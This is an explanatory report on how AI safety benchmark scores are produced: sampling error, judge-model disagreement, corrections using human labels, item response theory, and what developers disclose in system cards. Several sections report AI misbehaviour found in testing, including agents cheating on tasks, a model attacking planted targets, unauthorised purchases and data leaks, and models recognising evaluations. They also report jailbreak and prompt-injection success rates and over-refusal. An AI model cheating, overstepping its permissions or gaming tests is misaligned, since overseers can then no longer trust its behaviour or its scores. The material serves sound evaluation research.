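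Models X and Y show how much this matters. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Model | 200 items, one run | 200 items, ten runs | 2,000 items, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Y | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.49 |

Every item carries the same risk for X, so 2,000 answers are equally informative however the tester collects them. Y's score depends on how many of its weak spots happen to be among the 200 items, so even unlimited runs on those items would leave an error of 1.06 points.

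Treating Y's 2,000 answers to 200 items as 2,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.49 instead of the correct 1.12. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one evaluators typically report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

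Averaging helps more once the items are paired, because pairing removes much of the data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one run and no pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

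The benefit may be smaller for refusals of harmful requests. In Larsen's experiment, about 80% of requests received the same label across all five seeds even at temperature 1.0, which leaves little prediction noise to average away.

More runs are enough in one case, when the items tested are all that matter, as with a fixed list of requests that a model must never answer. There is then no wider population to generalise to, and only prediction noise remains. Wang compares this to a driving theory test whose questions are all public.

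### A tracker that states the number of attempts

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, labels its scores for chemical and biological misuse "Chance of a break within one attempt". On the chemical test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%. The label makes clear that these rates don't apply to someone who keeps trying. Over 50 independent attempts, Astra's rate could stay near 1.4% if its failures are all on a few items, or rise to about 51% if every item carries the same risk.

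Such labels can get lost when other people report the scores. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts" on a different test. If this means at least one success in 15 attempts, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce the figure. The model is far more vulnerable to attack if 94.3% of individual attempts succeeded.

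Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In one held in November 2026, participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. If every message had had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have had about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent well over 1,000 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 (26%) had any success. Presumably many people sent only a few messages, and skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes. A model's rate in such a contest therefore depends on who attacked it, although the contest hides the models' names, which should make it harder for participants to single one out.

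The tracker's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks has a different weakness, which is that it has only 25 scenarios, spread across 11 environments. Faisal reports that it repeats each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside that interval, but Neon's score is also uncertain, so this alone does not show that Opus cheats less. More repeats would narrow the intervals only up to a point, since the test would still have 25 scenarios. A paired comparison would be more informative, and it is possible because Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios. Gray Swan also publishes the results by model and environment, so readers can check whether Opus does better in most of the 11 environments or leads only because of one or two.

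## How the judge changes the score

The formulas for sampling error treat every verdict as correct. If the judge makes mistakes, testing more items makes a score more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

### What judges disagree about

Some disagreements come from different definitions of "unsafe", as with the refusal that goes on to explain telephone fraud. The items that most divided Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five judges were mainly borderline cases like this one. In some, the answer explained how something harmful works, such as how a data breach exposes private information. In others, it discussed the ethics of a hypothetical wrong. In each case the judge has to decide whether discussing a harm counts as helping with it.

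Judges can also disagree when they have the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models identical instructions and the same answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The judges differed less on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge to mark most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not give it. The judges seem to have disagreed about policy, which the instructions left open, rather than misread the answers.

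### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

By combining each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer, Khan and Hadfield-Menell could also measure how much the judge matters. A scorer is the judge model together with its instructions, scale and cut-off, and all five graded the same answers. Any difference between scorers on the same prompts therefore comes from the scoring alone. The ForbiddenQuestions prompts show how large it can be:

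| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Harmful-response rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer that is not a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 4 or more on a five-point scale | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

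The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also marked nearly everything unsafe on the other benchmarks' prompts, so its own prompts are not the main cause.

A scorer's strictness also depends on the prompts. On their own prompts, HarmEval's average was 0.57 and StrongREJECT's was 0.21, but on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts StrongREJECT was stricter. As with answer formats, adding a fixed number of points would not convert one scorer's results into another's.

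For the median model, the harmful-response rate had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed the same, and 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed the same. These figures appear to leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, and including it would have widened the gap. But the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and the test for a difference gave a *p*-value of 0.05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

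Rankings were unstable mainly in the middle, and agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm. For fraud, the average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy, so one benchmark's privacy ranking is a poor guide to another's. The benchmarks differed in both prompts and scorers, so the judge may be only part of the reason.

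### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Each scorer in that study had its own instructions, scale and cut-off, and three of the five shared a judge model, so the results cannot show which of these matters most. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the instructions. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 versions used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether they told the judge to check an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and whether they described the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

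| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Largest range from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Most of the variation came from rewording rather than from the two features Zhang set out to vary. One of the three wordings was the strictest for DeepSeek in all four combinations. Its expert-role versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of, for example, a "senior AI safety evaluator". The job title can't fully explain the strictness, because this wording was also the strictest in the versions without a role.

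Copyright requests account for most of the effect. Averaged over the six models, the harmful-response rate rose by about 12 points, from 5.7% under the most lenient judge instructions to 17.6% under the strictest. The rate on copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, and these requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they can explain about 10 of the 12 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and the judge rated no harassment answers harmful under any wording. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to the judge's wording.

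DeepSeek was the least safe model under every version, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet changed places. Sonnet also graded its own answers, which is another reason to be cautious about its rank.

Zhang also tried other judge models, but gave each a different share of the 12 versions, so their average scores are not directly comparable. GLM-5 marked 14.2% of answers harmful on average and Sonnet 7.9%, but GLM-5 had received only the strictest wordings. Sonnet marked about 17% harmful under those same wordings in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was slightly more lenient. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge or wording was most accurate.

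### When equally unsafe models get different scores

Suppose human experts have established which answers are really unsafe. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. If $a$ is the model's true harmful-response rate, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show,

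$$\text{expected score} = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

They give an example of two models that both answer unsafely half the time, graded by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The following error rates produce their figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

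Model B looks 14 points less safe because the judge flags its answers more readily, whether they are safe or not.

If the judge had the same error rates on both models, the expected difference between their scores would be

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(a_B-a_A).$$

With model A's error rates, the first factor is 0.60, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 6. The safer model still comes out ahead on average, so a mediocre judge can rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them.

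There is evidence that a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it is scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels, covering answers to direct requests and answers produced under attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge was 45% accurate on answers to direct requests from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

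These accuracies are lower than a judge would achieve on ordinary answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. On some requests in the study, the four judges nearly always agreed with each other but not with people, so a majority vote would not fix the problem.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Developers often describe a judge by how often it agrees with people, but *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026) shows why this is not enough. One of its authors labelled 624 answers by hand, and a judge model graded the same answers under an older set of instructions and a revised one. The judge's accuracy was 90.5% with the older instructions and 98.6% with the revised ones.

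Yet the older instructions gave the more accurate harmful-response rate. With the older instructions, the judge missed 30 of the 366 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29 of the 258 safe ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the judge flagged 365 answers in total. With the revised instructions, it flagged 369.

The errors would not cancel for a safer model. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful, the same error rates would produce a score of about 15% under the older instructions and 7% under the revised ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the general point that false positives account for most of the error when violations are rare. A judge can therefore do well on a balanced mix of answers and still greatly overestimate the harmful-response rate of a safe model.

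Judges also err in opposite directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge*, tested four judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it flagged about 117 answers for every 100 harmful ones. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The most lenient flagged six or seven answers for every 100 harmful ones, so it would make almost any model look safe.

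High agreement can be nearly meaningless when a judge gives almost every answer the same verdict, because its verdicts will then mostly match by chance. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated answers about regulated advice and automated decisions into five languages, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.7% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Command-A scored 0.09.

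### Correcting a score with human labels

If people label a sample of each model's answers, testers can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the formula for $a$:

$$\hat a = \frac{\text{observed score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This correction comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. It gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60 = 0.50$ for model A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60 = 0.50$ for model B, so the false difference disappears.

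The correction makes the result less precise because the error rates are also estimates. Suppose each model answers 400 items, and people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers from each. Before correction, the gap between A and B is 14 points with a margin of error of about 7, which looks like a clear difference. After correction, the expected gap is zero and the margin is about 17 points. With 200 labels per model, the margin would still be about 13 points even if the number of test items were unlimited.

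Choosing carefully which answers to label can reduce the margin. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. For a model that is rarely unsafe, most of the labels should go to safe answers, because the false-positive rate matters most.

Labelling only one model's answers and applying the resulting error rates to every other model saves money but can make the comparison less accurate. Correcting B's score with A's error rates would give $(0.60-0.16)/0.60 \approx 0.73$, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

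Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data, though on exam questions and not safety tests. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows what one judge, Mistral Large, would have led a tester to conclude:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
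| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion worse. Separate corrections avoided the confident mistake, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of each model's human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, so a bad judge distorts the estimate less. PPI++ identified the right leader but overstated the lead.

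Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR minus FPR for each model, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology test it was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Similar values for both models make a fair comparison more likely but do not guarantee one. On mathematics questions, the difference between the values could be due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

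Human labels also leave the judges' policy disagreements about financial advice unresolved. The correction only adjusts a score to the standard that the labellers applied, so scores from two developers whose labellers follow different standards will still not be comparable.

### Comparing models without human labels

Some testers have no labelled answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* considers a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run on its own computers. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses one model as an auditor to question the model under test and another as a judge to grade the conversation. The paper checks SimpleAudit in three ways.

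The first check is whether scores detect a known difference in safety. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions whose refusal behaviour had been removed. With the more reliable auditors and judges, an ordinary version outscored its altered counterpart in at least 89% of possible pairings of runs. The second check is whether scores depend mainly on the model under test. On a measure of how much variation in scores each factor explained after allowing for the others, the value was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

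The third check is stability. The score from a single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while a score based on nine runs was typically 0.9 points away. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the nine runs are among the ten used to calculate the average.

The researchers also compared their judges with GPT-5. Of the cases that GPT-5 considered serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless, while two larger judges each did so for about 10%. Judges often disagreed about the severity of a failure, but seldom by more than one step on the five-step scale. They recommend comparing score differences between models instead of absolute scores, because a judge's general strictness then mostly cancels out.

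That argument requires the judge to be about equally strict with both models, which none of the three checks tests. An ordinary model and its altered version presumably write in much the same style, so the first check would not reveal a judge that was harsher on another developer's style. In the second check, such a bias could look like a real difference between the models. The checks can be used to rule out a bad tool, but one that passes may still favour one model. A modest number of human labels for each candidate would be useful too.

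The Norwegian comparison also shows that a single score can hide a weakness in one area. The largest Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than the matching Gemma 3 model and had fewer of the most serious failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%). But on the scenarios about language, its rate of those failures was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's.

### Item response theory

A harmful-response rate gives every item equal weight, although some items distinguish between models much better than others. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult and how informative each item is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight benchmarks, with 5,255 items and 192 models, in work with the UK AI Security Institute. The probability that model $m$ gives the desired answer to item $j$ is

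$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $k_j$ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. If one model's ability is half a unit below an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit above, their chances of giving the desired answer are 44% and 56% with a discrimination of 0.5, and 18% and 82% with a discrimination of 3.

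Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for patterns. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. This fits with the low reliability coefficient of Gringras's composite index. The three factors group the benchmarks as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
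| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the first group but is scored in the opposite direction, rewarding models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it. Averaging the benchmarks would hide this trade-off and could favour a model that refuses too much, because more of them reward refusal.

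The three groups also match the three types of judge. This may be a coincidence, but AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, so one might expect them to be in the same group as HarmBench. Each benchmark's judge graded only that benchmark's answers, so the factors may partly reflect how the judges work. Regrading the answers with the other benchmarks' judges, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did, would help separate the two explanations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated concepts.

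Item response theory can also shorten tests. An adaptive test picks each item according to the model's earlier answers, favouring items that the model has about an even chance of passing. About ten such items ranked models almost as the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard do, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and 97% to 99% fewer items. The advantage of adaptive selection over random selection faded in longer tests. A short test is designed to reproduce the full benchmark's score, so it also reproduces the judge's errors.

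The method can detect some models that behave differently when tested. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious on selected items. A check for such patterns caught at least 80% of those runs, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were cautious throughout, because they looked like safer models. Comparing each model with its earlier ability estimate caught most of the rest. Models trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch.

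*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used the method to separate models that all score near the top. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which corresponds to a range of roughly 43 unsafe answers down to one. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers would add about 20 unsafe verdicts, so part of the apparent difference in ability could come from how the judge classifies each model's refusals.

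## What developers publish about how their scores were made

A reader can account for a biased judge, extra attempts or a long search over prompts only if the developer reports them. Developers usually report these in system cards, also called model reports, but the amount of detail varies between companies and between tests in the same card.

### One coding benchmark, many set-ups

Changes in method are best documented for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming benchmark. It tests capability, not safety, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published scores on it.

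Anthropic changed its set-up with nearly every release. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It averaged five runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, with reasoning on. For Opus 4.7 it averaged five runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks, starting with o3-mini, for which it averaged four runs. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3.

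Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier, but not systematically higher or lower. The missing tasks could shift a score by several points. If a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 76.3% to 80.9%, depending on how it does on the other 23. Switching reasoning on changes the system being tested, and readers can't tell from the published score how much this affects the result.

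OpenAI also changed how it scored AIME, a mathematics competition, so its scores for different models measure different things. It took the most common of 64 answers for o1 and the most common of eight for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped this voting and let the model use tools.

### Three model reports and a checklist

STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, lists what outside experts need to know about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams to object.

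For 16 of the 23 criteria, the study found at least one report that met them at least partly, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Accounts of individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which include giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions about risk. The lack of full elicitation details is especially serious because readers need them to judge how reassuring a low score on a dangerous-capability test is.

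All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures:

| Detail | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Pick one correct answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one correct answer |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question | No | No | No |
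| Full elicitation details | No | No | No |

The answer format had a large effect on the scores. Using the easier format, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1, which suggested no increase in a dangerous capability. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

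OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a multi-select virology test, which suggests the company has since adopted the harder format. That is an improvement, but readers cannot compare the new scores with o3's 59% as a result.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and publishing the questions could spread dangerous information or let later models learn the answers. But Reed and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell whether the questions require planning or only recalling facts. They think one example, partly blacked out if necessary, would help. STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details if a third party vouches for them.

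McCaslin, a member of the team, was also the lead author of STREAM, the standard the team was applying, and some of the grading was subjective. However, the three reports were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to assess, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than these results suggest.

### Robustness tests in a 2026 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change. For comparison, OpenAI includes scores for later versions of its older models, and these scores may differ from those published at launch.

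The table shows what OpenAI included in its descriptions of three robustness tests. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page.

| Detail | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Multi-turn jailbreaks | Gray Swan prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Not given | Not given | 1,810 |
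| Source of attacks | AI attackers aimed at earlier GPT models | AI attackers not used in training | Selected from Gray Swan's 2026 arenas |
| Attempts | Not given | Varied; one failure counts as a loss | 1, 10 and 15 |
| Judge | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off | On for Astra |

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed prompts. In the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say in its description whether Sol also had its safeguards on.

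The same card contains a much lower failure rate for prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. That figure is an average over single queries, so the number of attempts explains part of the difference, but only part. If attempts are independent, a rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts implies an average of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test. The attacks or the safeguards must have differed too. A writer could accurately quote either 0.21% or 8.5% as "Astra's prompt injection rate".

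Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also covers harmful requests and prompt injection, but its main measures differ from OpenAI's. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to single messages, in tests based on Anthropic's own usage policy. OpenAI reports the share of responses and actions that its own policies allow, in conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. If one company reported 99% and the other 90%, a reader would learn almost nothing about which model was safer.

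Developers that report results on the same benchmark may have run different tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking problems that OpenAI also uses. For one of its tests, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target in the testing system, to see whether a model would cheat by attacking it. This changed the test from one of hacking capability to one of propensity to cheat. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did.

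OpenAI also altered StrongREJECT, one of the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.2 card that it removed the examples on which all its models were consistently safe and used its own policy graders. If a model fails on 10 of 300 examples and the developer removes 200 that its models always pass, the model's failure rate rises from 3.3% to 10% although the model has not changed. The shorter test would also hide any failures by a rival's model on the removed examples.

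### When a card gives both versions

OpenAI sometimes publishes results under two settings, which lets readers see how much the choice matters. It tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that told them when to ask for the user's approval. These are the shares of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of data:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
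|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra leads Sol by 15.4 points without the policy and by 5.0 with it, and adding the policy reverses the order of Sol and Luna. Users get the policy by default, so the second column is closer to ordinary use, though the first is a better measure of what each model does without that instruction.

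The choice of scoring rule affects results on HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This adjustment lowered the older GPT-5.5's score from 58.4 to 56.5 and raised Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3, which put Astra ahead. OpenAI publishes the formula, both sets of scores and the average answer lengths, so readers can recalculate the result with a different penalty.

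### Which way tuning pushes a safety claim

On a test of dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could honestly publish a much lower score. OpenAI recommends calling such results lower bounds.

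Refusals also lower capability scores. Anthropic avoided this by using a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training when it tested how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

More tuning makes a model look better behaved on a refusal test. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

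Testing before release is meant to find and fix such problems, and the update may well have made the model safer. But a perfect score on the test that prompted the fix is weak evidence about other requests, just as a score on validation data is weak evidence about new data. A tester would need requests that OpenAI had not seen to find out whether the fix generalised.

OpenAI partly did this with its fixed jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra. Half came from an attacker that had not helped to produce Astra's training data. However, OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat its earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures overlap only by chance. If a benchmark contains only requests on which the older model failed, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer one on about 10%. OpenAI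 acknowledges that its older models' lower scores are expected and do not represent ordinary use.

The result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the testers try to defeat the safeguards. The UK institute's experts built their own harness to test GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single technique that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simpler prompts would have supported only a narrower claim.

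A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards, reproduces OpenAI's summary in the November post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If one model recognises tests more often than another, it may get the better safety score without being safer in use.

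Developers have a commercial incentive to score high on tests of useful capabilities, such as coding benchmarks that customers read, and low on tests of dangerous ones, such as hacking tests that could delay a release. Readers can look for signs of this bias by comparing the reasoning effort, tools and token budgets that a developer used for each. If it used maximum reasoning effort for coding and a lower setting for hacking, the hacking score deserves less trust, unless the developer shows that the lower setting worked at least as well.

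Models do not always score best at maximum effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first stated that the model did best at "max effort" on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Anthropic later corrected this to "high effort".

None of this shows that developers deliberately distort their safety results, and the cards contain many unflattering findings. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which required the company to add safeguards even for internal use. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. Readers still need to know the evaluation settings to judge how much an incentive could have affected a particular score.

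### Ordinary reasons for changing methods

Developers change many of their methods for ordinary reasons. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests because they no longer distinguished between recent models, which had nearly perfect scores. It also stopped using SWE-bench Verified after concluding that it had serious flaws. Developers may need to replace a test whose answers have leaked into training data, or fix a judge that makes mistakes. Models also increasingly learn to work with particular tools, so removing those tools to match a rival's set-up can understate the performance customers will get.

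In the hectic weeks before a release, a team may lose some of its planned runs to a computer failure and report an average of fewer runs because nobody has time to repeat them. Teams also make configuration errors. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card because the original tests had been misconfigured.

A reasonable decision can still bias a score if the team makes it after seeing the results. Dropping two of seven valid runs at random does not bias the score, but dropping the two worst is a selection rule that raises it. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases unless the developer explains which runs it left out and why. A developer that changes its method for good reasons can still compare its new models with its older ones by rerunning the older ones under the new method. This does not make its scores comparable with those of other developers,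 who may have kept the old method or adopted a different one.

### What evaluators should disclose

In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI recommends choosing a test's set-up according to the claim the test is meant to support. To estimate a capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up for that model. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should match the resources of relevant attackers. If a comparison uses set-ups optimised separately for each model, OpenAI recommends labelling it to make that clear.

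The guidance also specifies what a report should contain. The table compares it with STREAM's summary checklist:

| Detail | STREAM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or threat that the test addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards in place during the test | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation methods | Yes | Yes |
| Number of test items | Yes | Not listed |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Not listed |
| Agreement between an AI judge and people or other judges | Yes | Not listed |
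| Tokens, time and cost | Not listed | Yes |
| Checks for cheating, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance | Not listed | Yes |
| Number of configurations tried | Not listed | Not listed |
| Rule for choosing the reported configuration | Not listed | Not listed |

The two lists have different purposes, which explains some of the gaps. STREAM's current version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, mostly sets of questions, while OpenAI wrote mainly about agents that work through many steps. An evaluator could usefully combine the two lists.

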